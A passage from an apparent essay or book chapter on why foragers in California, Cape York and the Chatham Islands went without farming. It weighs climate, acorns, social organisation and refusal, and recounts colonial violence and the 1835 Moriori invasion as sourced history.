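Britain's herders could abandon their fields partly because few people lived nearby who might take them. Native Californians are a harder test of the idea that competition forces societies to farm, because there were many of them and maize farmers lived on their south-eastern border. When the Spanish founded their first mission there in July 1769, about 310,000 people lived in California, or about 0.7 per square kilometre, according to California State Parks' *A History of American Indians in California*. Other estimates range from 133,000 to 705,000, because researchers have to work back from records made after European diseases had arrived.

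Density varied widely within California. In *Environmental productivity predicts migration, demographic, and linguistic patterns in prehistoric California*, Codding and Jones (2013) compiled estimates for each language group and found that density rose steeply where more plants grew. It was below 0.2 people per square kilometre in the deserts and nearly 2 in parts of the north-west. In a later check, *Do counts of radiocarbon-dated archaeological sites reflect human population density?*, Codding, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that counties with higher estimated densities also had more dated archaeological sites. The relationship was loose, explaining about 29 percent of the variation.

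In *Orderly Anarchy* (2015), the anthropologist Robert Bettinger calls California the most densely settled part of aboriginal North America, including farming regions. That can only be true if Mexico, where farmers had built cities, is excluded. It would mean that, north of Mexico, people who ate acorns, salmon, shellfish and wild seeds lived more densely than maize growers.

### Maize on the border

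The Mohave and the Quechan (Yuma) lived along the lower Colorado River, on what is now the California-Arizona border. Each year they planted maize, beans and squash in the mud left by the river's floods, according to a McGraw Hill textbook chapter. Maize had reached the Southwest from Mexico by about 2000 BCE, and Graeber and Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* that Californians could hardly have failed to notice it. That is a safe inference for southern California, since traders carried shells from the Pacific coast to farming villages in the Southwest, but it is less certain for the peoples of California's far north-west, who lived some 1,000 kilometres from the nearest maize field.

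Archaeologists disagree about whether farming spread west of the river before Europeans came. Lawton, Wilke and colleagues (1976), in *Agriculture Among the Paiute of Owens Valley*, thought circumstantial evidence pointed to farming among the Cahuilla and several other desert peoples. Laylander (1995), in *The Question of Prehistoric Agriculture Among the Western Yumans*, found no substantial support for it among the peoples nearer the coast. The physical evidence is thin. San Diego Archaeological Center's *Prehistoric Agriculture* describes caches of maize cobs found near Jacumba, in the mountains east of San Diego, and pots holding seeds of nine domesticated plants. Some of those plants had arrived with Europeans, and the pots also held a piece of cloth made after 1850. Even if Lawton, Wilke and colleagues are right, farming reached only the desert margin, and most Californians grew no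 food crops.

### Growing plants without farming

Californians knew how to cultivate plants. Ethnographers recorded the Yurok, Karuk and Hupa, who lived around the Klamath River in the north-west, sowing tobacco in the ash of plots they had burned. These peoples were among the furthest from any maize field and may never have seen maize, but they understood that they could sow a seed and harvest the plant.

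Many groups also managed wild plants on a large scale by burning, clearing and pruning. Discover's *Keepers of the Oaks* credits careful burning for much of the acorn abundance. The most elaborate system was in Owens Valley, a dry trough east of the Sierra Nevada, where the Paiute irrigated wild plants. The anthropologist Julian Steward learned how it worked from Paiute elders in the 1920s. Each spring the people near present-day Bishop elected a head irrigator. The men dammed a creek with boulders, brush and mud to send the water into a main ditch several kilometres long, and the irrigator spread it from there through small channels. People collected the fish stranded in the dry creek bed. In autumn they broke the dam and collected the fish stranded in the ditch, and the women dug up the crop with sticks. They had two large plots and watered a different one each year.

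The main plants were yellow nutsedge, which has small edible tubers, and blue dicks, a wildflower with an edible bulb-like root. Steward had been told that the Paiute did not plant, so he thought they were "on the verge of agriculture". Lawton and colleagues disagreed, partly because Captain John Davidson, who visited in 1859, wrote in an army report that the Paiute did replant the tubers. Nobody has shown that either plant changed genetically under their care, so they were cultivating without domesticates. Their way of gathering seeds would also have worked against such a change, because knocking ripe seeds loose into a basket favours wild plants, whose seeds fall easily.

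The Paiute were irrigating land in Owens Valley before Spanish or American settlers arrived. Haverstock, Jayko and Williams (2025) established this in *The archaeological search for Nüümü (Paiute) agriculture in Payahuunadü (Owens Valley), California*, after decades in which nobody could rule out that the Paiute had copied irrigation from the settlers. The team followed the route of a government surveyor who had mapped the area in the 1850s, and found stone dams and ditches that had turned a dry wash into a canal. Radiocarbon dates on rootlets from the silt behind the dams put the start of irrigation between about 1319 and 1438 CE. The surveyor had mapped about 3,600 acres (15 square kilometres) of irrigated fields, and Haverstock and colleagues extrapolate that the total in Round Valley, at the northern end of Owens Valley, exceeded 9,000 acres. Even 3,600 acres is a lot of irrigated land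 for a valley population of perhaps 2,000.

The Owens Valley Paiute had ditches, fields, fallow years and an elected water manager, but they did not grow maize. Lack of skill or a dislike of hard work may have kept other Californians from farming, but neither explains the Paiute case.

### Dry summers

The simplest explanation is that the available crops would not grow. Most of California gets its rain in winter, and maize, beans and squash need it in summer. Vilela, Fristoe and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns*, tested this idea worldwide by working out which climates suit 105 of the first domesticated species and mapping where each could have grown. Many would have done well in California's Central Valley, now one of the most productive farming regions in the world, but few of those were domesticated within 8,000 kilometres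 of it.

The team tried many distances and kept the one that best matched where farming peoples lived, so the 8,000-kilometre limit is weaker support than it looks. The broader point does not depend on it. Wheat and barley come from the Fertile Crescent, which has winter rain and dry summers like California's, and they grew well as soon as Spanish missionaries brought them.

Irrigation can make up for a dry summer. The Mohave and Quechan grew maize in a far drier place than the Central Valley because the Colorado River watered it. The Owens Valley Paiute irrigated all summer, and their growing season averaged 144 days, long enough for some Southwestern maize. Yet Steward noted that they grew none of the Southwest's crops. Dry summers cannot be the reason there, but cold nights at 1,200 metres may have been a difficulty, or the seed may never have reached them.

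The Paiute asked for help with farming, which counts against the idea that Californians had rejected it on principle. In 1858 a delegation from the Owens Lake region visited a government agency and asked for a teacher and help with planting the next season. A year later the people Davidson met asked for seeds and simple farming tools. They also asked for a military post and government protection, so their request may have been partly diplomacy towards the newcomers they saw coming. The 1858 delegation may also have come from the lake itself, where nobody irrigated.

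### Acorns

In 1917 the anthropologist Herbert Spinden proposed that Californians did not take up farming because they already had acorns. People had to shell the acorns, pound them into meal and rinse out the bitter tannins with water before cooking. But acorns contain up to 18 percent fat, compared with about 2 percent in wheat and maize. They could be stored in the shell for a year or more, and they ripened in autumn, just before the season when there was least to gather.

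Whether acorns were a good bargain for the labour has been a long argument. In 1987 the archaeologist Mark Basgall argued that pounding and rinsing made them so costly that people turned to them only when population growth left no choice. Rosenthal and Hildebrandt (2019), in *Acorns in Pre-Contact California*, compared them with the alternatives. Published estimates of the food energy from an hour's work, not counting the time spent finding the food, are:

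| Wild food | Kilocalories per hour |
|---|---|
| Acorns (five species) | 793 to 1,276 |
| Pinyon pine nuts | 841 to 1,408 |
| Most small seeds | 266 to 504 |
| Cattail and bulrush roots | 128 to 267 |
| Blue dicks | 50 to 239 |

Two kinds of small seed did about as well as acorns, but the general ranking is clear and the archaeological evidence supports it. People began eating acorns without a crisis forcing them to. Charred acorn hulls turn up at five of the eight central Californian sites from about 8300 to 5900 BCE, and at all 21 sites from the next few thousand years.

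Acorns were not obviously better than crops, though. Bowles put cultivated cereals at 1,041 kilocalories per hour before corrections, which is in the middle of the acorn range. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but there is no sign in them that acorn eaters got much more food for their time than maize farmers. Acorns do have the advantages of needing no cleared field and largely avoiding the long delay between work and meal that Bowles corrected for. People do most of the work on the day they eat the acorns, in winter, when there is little else to do.

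Nut trees were scarce on the floor of the Sacramento Valley, so if acorns were what kept farming out, people there should have been the first to want crops. According to *Early Limits to the Central California Acorn Economy*, they turned instead to small wild seeds such as goosefoot, much earlier than their neighbours in the hills and around San Francisco Bay. Goosefoot yields about 430 kilocalories an hour of work, less than half of Bowles's figure for cereals. In the interior more generally, the amount of small seed in archaeological sites rose almost tenfold after about 950 CE. People working that hard for food would probably have gained from a cereal that grew well, which makes it more likely that they did not have one. Acorns therefore explain how Californians could live so densely without crops, but not why people with few acorns also went without them.

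Winterhalder and Kennett (2020), in *Seven behavioral ecology reasons for persistence of foragers with cultivars*, distinguish between how much food a plant returns for an hour of work and how much of it the land can yield. A low-yield plant stays a small part of the diet, however worthwhile it is to pick. A high-yield plant feeds more people, who then use up the better foods and come to depend on it. The high-yield plant was usually a crop elsewhere, but in much of California it was the acorn, and the population grew without needing planted fields. The drawbacks were similar to those of depending on a crop. *Late Holocene Paleodietary Patterns Among the Ancestral Ohlone* describes people around San Francisco Bay relying more over time on acorns and seeds, and on small animals in place of large ones.

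### Private stores and small groups

Bettinger's explanation is about how people organised themselves. He argues that Californians' small groups were a recent development, from the last 1,500 years. Older theories ranked societies in stages, from small family groups up to states, and placed Californians at an early stage.

The bow came first. Before Californians had it, hunting was unreliable, so people lived in larger groups and shared what they caught. Sharing discouraged the dull work of gathering and pounding plants, because whoever did more of it fed those who did less. The bow made hunters successful enough for a few related families to manage alone, and among close relatives freeloading was mostly no longer a problem. People then came to treat gathered plants as the property of the family that gathered them. Small groups could now live side by side and still work hard, since nobody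 could claim a neighbour's acorns. Finally, shell money let families trade without a chief to enforce the bargain. Bettinger calls the result "orderly anarchy".

On this argument, Californians did intensify their use of wild plants, working harder to get more food from the same land. Private stores removed the need for crops, and for the larger, more hierarchical societies that often came with them.

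Acorns suited this arrangement because they were not worth stealing, which mattered to families with no chief to protect them. Dried salmon is ready to eat, but stored acorns still need several days of pounding. Bettinger reports that some northern Californian groups with access to both chose acorns for this reason. Maize is closer to salmon, because its grower does months of work before storing the harvest.

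Bettinger's account may explain why densities rose so high in the last centuries before the Spanish arrived, but the changes it describes came too late to be the original reason Californians went without crops. Farmers in the Southwest had been growing maize for about 2,500 years before those changes began, and Californians did without it throughout that time. Acorn remains in central California were already increasing from about 550 BCE, roughly a thousand years before the bow arrived.

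Graeber and Wengrow prefer a political explanation. In their book, they describe Californians as "anti-agricultural" and point out that nearly every people on the eastern seaboard took up some food crops, while none on the West Coast did. Their fuller argument is in *Many Seasons Ago* (2018), which proposes that neighbouring societies often define themselves against one another. But the main evidence there is about how groups of foragers differed in slavery, which was common on the coast to the north and rare in California.

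The uniformity is better evidence for the climate than for a political decision. By Bettinger's count, California had nearly a third of the native languages north of Mexico on 2 percent of the land. Hundreds of small, independent communities are quite likely to have had the same dry summers, but unlikely to have made the same political decision and kept to it. Summers are wet on the eastern seaboard, where people did take up maize.

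So for most of California, the refusal was only partly a choice. People knew how to plant, and those in the south knew of maize, but the maize available to them would have needed irrigation and wasn't clearly better than the food they had. California is therefore weaker evidence against universal adoption than Denmark, where the neighbours' crops grew well as soon as somebody planted them. It is useful mainly for what it shows about competition.

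### What the river farmers could do

There were few farmers on the Colorado River. Codding and Jones used estimates of 3,000 Mohave, 2,500 Quechan and 1,000 Halchidhoma. These groups were capable fighters, but they mostly fought each other, and in the 1820s the Mohave and Quechan drove the Halchidhoma off the river. Small parties of Mohave crossed the desert to trade on the coast and could have raided there, but the people they would have met had bows and clubs too.

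The maize farmers could not have taken California and farmed it. Their method depended on a river that flooded at the right time, and the coast had no such river. California's dry summers kept out both maize and the people who grew it. The farmers who eventually came to Denmark could put the foragers' land to better use than the foragers did, but maize farmers had no use for the land in California.

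Competition changed who lived in California, but the groups that displaced others were also foragers. Codding and Jones argue that newcomers generally failed to displace people in rich, crowded areas and succeeded in poor, thinly settled ones. When speakers of the Numic languages, including the Paiute, spread through the eastern deserts within the last 2,000 years, they stopped at the edge of the productive land. The exceptions were groups who took over rich country in the north-west between about 500 and 1200 CE. They caught and stored salmon, stayed in one place all year, and probably brought the bow, so they could shut out people who came and went with the seasons. These dates are rough and rest largely on comparing languages, but the pattern is an example of Dafoe's mechanism operating without farming. Californians had to keep up with neighbours whose advantages were nets, storehouses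 and bows.

### The missions and the Gold Rush

Colonizers from much further away ended this way of life. From 1769, Franciscan priests backed by Spanish soldiers built a chain of 21 missions near the coast. They brought native people in, often by force, and put them to work growing wheat and herding cattle. Disease spread quickly in these crowded settlements and beyond them. By 1846, when the United States began its conquest of California, about 150,000 native people remained, roughly half the estimated number in 1769.

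The next fall was faster, to 30,000 people by 1873. USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* summarises the historian's argument that the losses came from disease, hunger and displacement, as well as systematic killing, abduction and forced labour, and that together these meet the legal definition of genocide. Historians' estimates of violent deaths range from under 2,000 to about 16,000. Most of the settlers came for the gold discovered in 1848, and few had any interest in how California Indians got their food.

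Owens Valley escaped the Gold Rush of 1849 because it was off the main routes. When settlers came later, the Paiute's fields did not protect the tribe. The government surveyor had written that the soil was first-rate and the land mostly irrigated by Indians, and these notes became part of the public land record. Haverstock and colleagues describe how the notes, along with reports from soldiers and prospectors, advertised good farmland. Settlers moved in, fighting followed, and in 1863 the US Army marched the Paiute to Fort Tejon, nearly 400 kilometres away. Some returned, and their families farmed small allotments along the same creeks, partly with the old ditches.

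Californians probably did not lose their land for lack of farming. The best comparison is with the farmers on the Colorado River, including the Quechan, who in 1781 destroyed two Spanish settlements at their river crossing and closed the overland route to California. The peoples of the mission coast never managed this. But many foragers in the interior also stayed outside Spanish control, and outside Mexican control after Mexico became independent in 1821, so distance and difficult country probably mattered more than farming. Once the United States arrived, its army defeated the Quechan and Mohave within about ten years. Farming peoples in the east had already lost most of their land to the United States.

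The newcomers' advantages did depend on farming. Only farming could have supported states with ocean-going ships, firearms and millions of people, and long contact with crowded towns and livestock had exposed Europeans to diseases that Californians had never encountered. But these advantages took thousands of years and most of a continent to develop, and a Californian village that had planted maize in 1500 would not have had them by 1769. Enforcement by competition did work in the end, but not by punishing a mistake that Californians could have corrected. Living without crops was safe against every neighbour they knew, and they could not have prepared for a power they had never heard of.

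## Northern Australia: foragers beside gardeners

Most Californians lived far from the nearest maize field, but the foragers of Cape York, Australia's north-eastern peninsula, lived a short canoe trip from their neighbours' gardens. The Torres Strait, about 150 kilometres wide and dotted with islands, separates the peninsula from New Guinea. New Guineans and many of the islanders grew yams and bananas, but early visitors saw no one growing them on Cape York.

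John MacGillivray was the naturalist on a British survey ship that visited the strait in the late 1840s. His *Narrative of the Voyage of H.M.S. Rattlesnake* (1852) describes how gardening became sparser towards the south. On Murray and Darnley islands, in the east, people cultivated a good deal of land in small patches. On the Prince of Wales group, within about 20 kilometres of the mainland, gardens were few and small, and nobody tried to grow bananas. MacGillivray saw no gardens on the mainland.

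The Kaurareg, the people of the Prince of Wales group, are the most useful comparison. Their language was related to those of the mainland, and MacGillivray thought they were Australians who had taken up Papuan customs. People much like those of Cape York had therefore learned to garden in the same climate and beside the same sea. The Kaurareg were on friendly terms with the Gudang, who lived at the tip of the peninsula, and traded mainland spears northwards for bows, bamboo pipes and knives. *A contextualised review of genomic evidence for gene flow events between Papuans* (Wasef, Wrobel and colleagues, 2021) notes that marriages between mainlanders and islanders are also well documented. With this much contact, the mainland foragers almost certainly knew about gardening.

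Aboriginal people also adopted outrigger canoes, harpoons and several kinds of fishing gear from the north. MacGillivray found the same type of canoe 800 kilometres down the east coast. This does not fit an older explanation that Aboriginal people were too conservative to adopt anything new.

### Bananas on Mabuyag

The best evidence for how long the foragers lived near gardeners comes from Mabuyag, a small island in the western strait. In *Multidisciplinary evidence for early banana (Musa cvs.) cultivation on Mabuyag Island*, Williams, Wright and colleagues (2020) studied soil from an abandoned terrace. They found starch grains, charcoal and phytoliths, which are microscopic silica bodies that form inside plants and remain after the plants decay. Archaeology's *2,000-Year-Old Evidence of Cultivated Bananas Identified* (2020) reports that the team found no trace of wild bananas, so people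 probably brought the plants there.

Gardeners were certainly living in the western strait by about 600 CE and may have been there some eight centuries earlier. The published abstract of a study of banana growing there, reproduced by the website Southeast Asian Archaeology (2020), dates banana cultivation, terrace building and a dramatic change in the surroundings to between about 574 and 657 CE. An accepted draft of the study put the first planting between about 195 BCE and 20 CE, but the abstract describes only light management of plants in that period. The date in news reports, which said that islanders were growing bananas more than 2,000 years ago, is therefore less secure than it sounds.

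### Why the gardens stopped at the coast

Poor soil and a long dry season, the simplest explanation, do not account for the absence of gardens on the mainland. The islands have the same seasons, and people there planted in October, just before the rains. They burned branches to clear a patch, loosened the ground with a sharpened stick and set out pieces of yam, each with a pole to climb. The main variety fed them through most of the dry season. Rich volcanic soil helps to explain why the eastern islands had the largest gardens, but people also built terraces on Mabuyag, which lacks such soil. Wild yams grew on Cape York, so the ground there could support tubers, though poor soil may have kept any gardens small.

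Good wild food is a better explanation, but it is incomplete because Cape York and the islands both had turtle, dugong, fish and shellfish. Small, crowded islands lack room for wild roots and fruit, so islanders may have gardened to get starch that mainlanders could dig up. Prince of Wales Island, the largest in the strait, had few gardens, which would fit this explanation. But the islands further north were also closer to New Guinea's gardeners, and that alone could have produced the same pattern.

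The Kaurareg gardens also did little to feed people in the hungriest part of the year. According to MacGillivray, when the rains set in, both the Gudang on Cape York and the Kaurareg on Prince of Wales Island lived mainly on a grey paste made from mangrove sprouts, which they seemed to eat out of necessity.

People who moved with the seasons might not have wanted to be tied to a plot, but moving would have made gardening a nuisance at some times of year, not impossible. Yam gardens needed no fence, and some islanders who lived among gardens sailed away for a month or more to hunt turtle. The foragers also did not move all year. Keen (2021), in *Foragers or Farmers*, describes people on eastern Cape York living in quite large camps near the beach through the wet season, when yams grow.

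Anthropologists have also pointed to the duty to share food with relatives. This could have discouraged planting, just as Bettinger thinks sharing once discouraged plant gathering in California. MacGillivray noticed that mainlanders feasted on a turtle until it was gone, whereas islanders dried some of the meat for voyages. Greater pressure to share on the mainland could explain this, but people who do not make long voyages also have less need of dried meat. Mainlanders recognised private rights in land, which passed from parents to children, so a gardener would have had a secure plot. It is unknown whether they could have kept the crop, and islanders had relatives to feed as well.

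The remaining explanation is that people saw gardening and did not want it, and some of them here said why. The anthropologist Peter Sutton, who lived with Wik people on Cape York in the 1970s, collected such remarks in *Farmers or Hunter-gatherers?*, a 2021 book with the archaeologist Keryn Walshe. *Contested grounds*, Bennetts's review of the book, quotes Johnny Walker, a senior Kuku Yalanji man, who said in the early 1980s that his people already knew where to find plant food and asked why they should "have to hoe and bother with a farm". *Spiritual Management of the Cosmos* (Godfrey 2021) quotes others from the same book, including Johnny Flinders, from eastern Cape York. When a geographer asked him why people there did not sow plants, he answered, "No, he grow himself!"

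Some of these answers rest on religion as well as convenience. An Arnhem Land woman who saw a missionary worrying about dying plants said that Ancestral Beings had left her people their food, so they only had to collect it when it was ripe. On Bathurst Island, people told a missionary that burying good yams wasted them, and that he should sing and dance to the spirits instead. Foragers elsewhere in Australia held ceremonies to keep particular animals and plants plentiful, so in their view they were already doing the work that made food grow.

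These remarks are the most direct evidence of refusal in the cases so far, but all date from the twentieth century, when people could also get flour from missions and shops. Some of the speakers were looking at mission gardens, not at those of the Torres Strait, and Sutton and Walshe chose the remarks to support an argument. The remarks show that contempt for gardening was widespread among people who had seen it, and probably old, but they cannot explain why people on Cape York did not plant bananas in 600 CE.

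Denham, Donohue and Booth (2009), in *Horticultural experimentation in Northern Australia reconsidered*, suggest that people grew bananas, yams and taro in northern Australia before about 6000 BCE, when rising seas cut it off from New Guinea. If so, people there later stopped gardening. The three researchers offer this as one of several hypotheses, and the plants could have arrived much later.

### Were they farmers already?

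One of Australia's best-selling history books, Bruce Pascoe's *Dark Emu* (2014), denies that Aboriginal people were foragers. Pascoe used the journals of explorers and settlers to argue that Aboriginal people had planted, irrigated and stored crops, built permanent houses and farmed fish. Most of his evidence comes from further south, but if the book were right, the mainland would not be a case of people going without farming, and so could not be a case of people refusing it.

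Sutton and Walshe's book is the fullest reply. They argue that the first Australians were skilled foragers who managed the land chiefly with fire and ceremony. Bennetts reports that two of their strongest points come from Sutton's own fieldwork. In months of living off the land with Wik people, Sutton saw them leave yam stalks undisturbed when they took the tubers, but nothing else that resembled farming. The two languages of the Torres Strait also have many words for gardening, while about forty dictionaries of mainland languages list almost none except loans from English.

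Keen, an anthropologist, checked Pascoe's sources and reached much the same conclusion. Pascoe quotes John Hunter, a First Fleet captain, who saw riverbanks near Sydney dug so thoroughly for roots that they looked ploughed. Pascoe presents them as yam gardens but leaves out the next sentence, in which Hunter calls the yams wild. The largest grain store in the records, seen in 1871, held about a tonne of grass seed. That would have fed thirty people for two months if they ate around 200 kilograms each a year, as people who live on cereals do. The native grasses of the Cooper Basin, in the dry interior, still shed their seed at a touch, as wild cereals do. People sometimes scattered a little seed, but nobody recorded them saving grain to sow.

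Not every archaeologist thinks this settles the question. Peter White first asked in 1971 why northern Australians had not taken up New Guinea's gardening. In *Revisiting the ‘Neolithic Problem’ in Australia* (2011), he says that agriculture may have occurred in parts of the continent. In Western Australia, an explorer in 1839 found yam grounds several kilometres across, with deep wells and solid huts nearby. White also argues that Europeans were often describing societies already devastated by disease, which sometimes arrived before they did and killed half a group or more within a year or so. This is a good reason to think the journals are incomplete, but it does not explain the missing words.

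Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Women in northern Australia cut the top off a yam and put it back in the ground to grow again. Sutton and Walshe call this conservation, while others would call it planting. Under one common definition, a society is agricultural only if it gets more than half its calories from domesticates. White points out that many New Guinea societies would probably fail that test, and that few people would have called the users of the Western Australian yam grounds hunter-gatherers if those grounds had been found in New Guinea. Root crops make it harder to tell farmers from foragers because people can cultivate them for a very long time without changing their form, so archaeologists may not be able to tell from remains who was a farmer.

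Mainland Australians were foragers if farming means depending substantially on domesticates, as were the Californians who burned and sowed without growing food crops. If farming means deliberately helping useful plants to grow, mainland Australians were farmers, but so were most other foragers. Whether Australians saved seed or lived in one place all year does not depend on the definition, and Pascoe's case on both points is weak.

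Keen thinks that Pascoe and some of Pascoe's harshest critics wrongly assume that farming is the more advanced way of life and that foraging is something to be ashamed of. Aboriginal scholars have disagreed about *Dark Emu*. Marcia Langton praised it as the most important book on Australia, while Hannah McGlade and Victoria Grieve-Williams welcomed the reply to it.

### The eel channels of Budj Bim

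Budj Bim, in south-west Victoria, is the hardest case to classify. The Gunditjmara people dug channels and built stone walls across old lava flows there, so that water carried migrating eels into places where people could trap them in woven baskets. The oldest stonework may date from between about 5000 and 4000 BCE. White cites reports of thousands of yards of trenching and banking, with villages nearby and frequent fighting over territory.

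Pascoe relied on the archaeologist Heather Builth, who estimated that about 10,000 people lived there in large settlements and smoked eels in hollow trees to store them. Keen and Walshe doubt much of this. Builth's population figure assumes that most of the stone circles in the area were house foundations, but circles also form when stones collect round a large tree that later burns or rots. The fats that Builth found inside hollow trees may not have come from eels, and nobody compared them with soil outside. Builth also used an old picture to show a man smoking eels, but the uncropped version shows people smoking possums out of trees.

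Keen also objects that nobody has found evidence of people breeding eels there. This is a poor test, because the eels of southern Australia spawn far out at sea, and even modern eel farms raise young caught in the wild. Channels that brought eels to where people could hold and harvest them come close to what those farms do. UNESCO, which made Budj Bim a World Heritage site in 2019, calls it aquaculture. Whatever the right word, the Gunditjmara put great labour into a wild food supply without domesticating anything. Walshe adds that works on this scale were exceptional, so we can infer little from Budj Bim about the rest of the continent.

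### The sea, and what came over it

The foragers of Cape York lived beside gardeners for at least 1,200 years, and perhaps 2,000. The Torres Strait was a busy waterway, so the sea probably did not protect them from conquest as it protected Japan. One Kaurareg canoe that MacGillivray measured was nearly 14 metres long and could carry 25 people. Late in 1848 the Kaurareg crossed to the mainland in six canoes to avenge a murdered man. They killed six people, none of them involved in the murder, and took their heads home.

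They did not stay, and the genetic evidence suggests that earlier raiders and traders seldom did either. Wasef and colleagues reviewed the DNA available from Cape York and found no sign of substantial migration from New Guinea or the islands after the strait flooded. Male lineages from ancient remains there belong to two groups that geneticists have not found in Papuans. Two old hair samples from Mapoon, on the west coast, carry a maternal line from New Guinea or the islands, perhaps through occasional marriage. There are few samples, and little is known about the islanders' own DNA, so the review could have missed a small settlement.

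The gardeners' circumstances explain this better than the water does. They lived in small numbers on small islands, and MacGillivray heard that the New Guineans to their north ate mainly pigs and sago, a starch from a swamp palm. There was no dense farming population in need of new fields. Gardening also gave the islanders no clear military advantage. The Kaurareg could get powerful bows from the north, but they preferred to fight with spears that mainlanders made.

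The British had a much larger advantage. They founded their first colony in 1788 at Sydney, more than 2,000 kilometres to the south, and colonisation took most of a century to reach the peninsula. Hansen notes in *Cape York Peninsula* that Europeans seldom visited before the later nineteenth century. After that, colonists took the land, and disease and violence greatly reduced the Aboriginal population.

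The absence of farming did give the colonists an argument. James Cook wrote in 1770 that he had not seen an inch of cultivated land in the whole country, and colonial law treated Australia as land that had belonged to nobody. But gardening did not protect the Murray Islanders, whose islands Queensland annexed in 1879 although they had unfenced but well-established plots and clear rules about who owned them. The case of Eddie Mabo, a Murray Islander, led the High Court to reject the doctrine in 1992.

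## The Chatham Islands and northern Thailand: farmers' descendants who foraged

The foragers of Cape York lived near gardens but did not plant their own. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands foraged even though their ancestors had been gardeners, and the same is probably true of the Mlabri of northern Thailand. Both groups are better examples of a return to foraging than the Pitted Ware people, who descended mostly from foragers, or the Britons who stopped growing cereals but kept their cattle.

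### Crops that would not grow

The Chatham Islands lie 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesians, who took sweet potatoes (kūmara), taro and yams with them as they settled new islands. According to *Chatham Islands* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, three or four canoes arrived in the 1400s, some from New Zealand and at least one possibly straight from eastern Polynesia. In RNZ's *Testing finds Chatham Islands’ waka Rēkohu from mid 1400s*, the archaeologist Justin Maxwell puts the first arrival between 1450 and 1650. In Moriori tradition, the canoes found people already living there.

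The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which settled Moriori claims against the state, includes a history that both sides agreed on and a longer account by the Moriori. In the Moriori account, two voyages brought kūmara, but the plants died both times. The islands were also too cool for taro and yams. The first settlers knew how to farm but had no crop that would grow, so unlike the Danish foragers, they did not refuse farming.

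The Moriori lived mainly on fish that they netted off the rocky shores. They also ate shellfish, eels, birds and seals, and wore the seals' skins. The islands had no trees large enough for ocean-going canoes, so they built rafts of flax stalks and kelp that let the waves wash through. They used these rafts to collect albatross chicks from outlying rocks.

One food plant did thrive, the kōpi tree, which the settlers had brought with them. Mainlanders call it karaka, and its kernels are edible once people have removed the poison. Maxwell, Howarth and colleagues (2016), in *The timing and importance of arboriculture and agroforestry*, argue that the Moriori propagated the tree and managed the forest for food, fuel and building material. According to the deed, they also chose trees with larger fruit and cleared away competing plants. If that changed the tree genetically, they had domesticated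 it and were closer to farming than the word "foragers" suggests. But they had no fields, and most of their food came from the sea.

About 2,000 people lived this way, many more than the Māori of the much larger southern South Island, who had few crops and no karaka trees. The land could have supported farming. After 1835 newcomers grew large quantities of potatoes in sheltered gardens and sold them to whalers and the Australian goldfields. Potatoes reached this part of the world only on European ships, so for most of their history the Moriori could not have chosen to farm. If visiting sealers brought seed potatoes after 1800, the Moriori had about one generation to take them up.

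### Nunuku's law

The Moriori did make a deliberate choice about killing. In their traditions, fighting broke out about a generation after the main canoes arrived, when another canoe brought old enemies from the homeland. Nunuku-whenua, a leader related to both sides, forbade killing and cannibalism and cursed anyone who disobeyed. Men could still fight with wooden staffs, but they had to stop as soon as anyone bled.

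The Moriori passed the law on through a ceremony. They had laid their weapons on an altar, and when a boy came of age his father took one down, handed it to him and explained that it could kill. The boy put it back as a promise never to take a life. The Moriori regarded this as a covenant with their gods, who alone had power over life and death, and they ostracised people who broke it.

Conditions on the islands made the law easier to keep. Food was plentiful and there were no outside enemies. In another article for the encyclopedia, Davis and Solomon describe nine tribes whose chiefs gained their position by skill in fishing or bird-catching, not by birth, which probably left less to fight over. Nobody could marry even a third cousin, so many people must have had in-laws in other groups. An outcast could not leave the islands with only rafts to travel on, and a killing would have been hard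 to hide among 2,000 people.

The Moriori law against killing was probably younger than tradition suggests. Davis and Solomon write of 600 years of peace, and the deed gives 500. If Maxwell is right that nobody arrived before 1450, the law had lasted less than four centuries by 1835. That is still a long time, though the deed states only that the Moriori "largely" honoured it.

Its first test with outsiders came in 1791, when the British ship *Chatham* was blown off course and reached the islands. Sailors shot and killed a man named Tamakaroro in a quarrel over a fishing net. According to RNZ, the Moriori met, punished their own men who had been involved, and resolved to go to great lengths to keep the peace with future visitors.

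### The invasion of 1835

The invaders were themselves refugees. In the 1820s, pressure from neighbours with muskets led several tribes in Taranaki, on New Zealand's North Island, to move south to Cook Strait. Two of them, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, then quarrelled with others there and looked for somewhere else to live. A man who had visited the Chathams told them about the birds, eels and karaka, and about people who "do not understand how to fight, and they have no weapons".

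In November 1835 they seized a trading ship, the *Rodney*, in Wellington Harbour. It carried about 470 people to the islands and brought another 430 in December. Virtual New Zealand, a website that draws on the historian Michael King, lists guns, axes and clubs among their weapons. Most of the first group were sick when they landed because the ship was overcrowded and short of water. The Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then walked across the land to claim it, as their custom required, and killed the few who resisted.

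Early in 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki and debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Tapata and Torea, answered that Nunuku's law was a sacred covenant. The meeting decided to offer peace and a share of the land. When they returned to their villages, the invaders attacked them.

European diseases had already reduced the Moriori from about 2,000 to under 1,700 by 1835. According to Māori accounts from the 1870s, the invaders killed around 300 Moriori, or about one-sixth of the population. They enslaved the rest. Fewer than 300 Moriori were alive in 1848, and later counts found 160 in 1861 and 101 in 1862.

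Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, so about four in five came after the first killings. People died of disease and overwork, their captors killed others, and some died of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. The invaders also forbade the Moriori to marry or have children, so few births replaced the dead. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, after it had begun abolishing slavery in its colonies, but stationed no official there until 1855. A magistrate proclaimed the Moriori free in 1863. In 1870 a court awarded more than 97 percent of the land to the invaders, although nearly all of them had already returned to Taranaki.

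### The myth of an earlier people

For much of the twentieth century, New Zealanders learned a different story, in which the Moriori were an inferior race who had lived in New Zealand before the Māori and fled from them to the Chathams. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty settlements, traces this partly to the state's *School Journal*, which taught it to children in 1916 and 1946.

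Every part of this myth is wrong. The Moriori have the same Polynesian ancestry as the Māori, and their language is closely related to an early southern Māori dialect. They became a distinct people on the Chathams, and nobody drove them there from the mainland. The myth also made them look like survivors from a time before farming, although their ancestors had been farmers.

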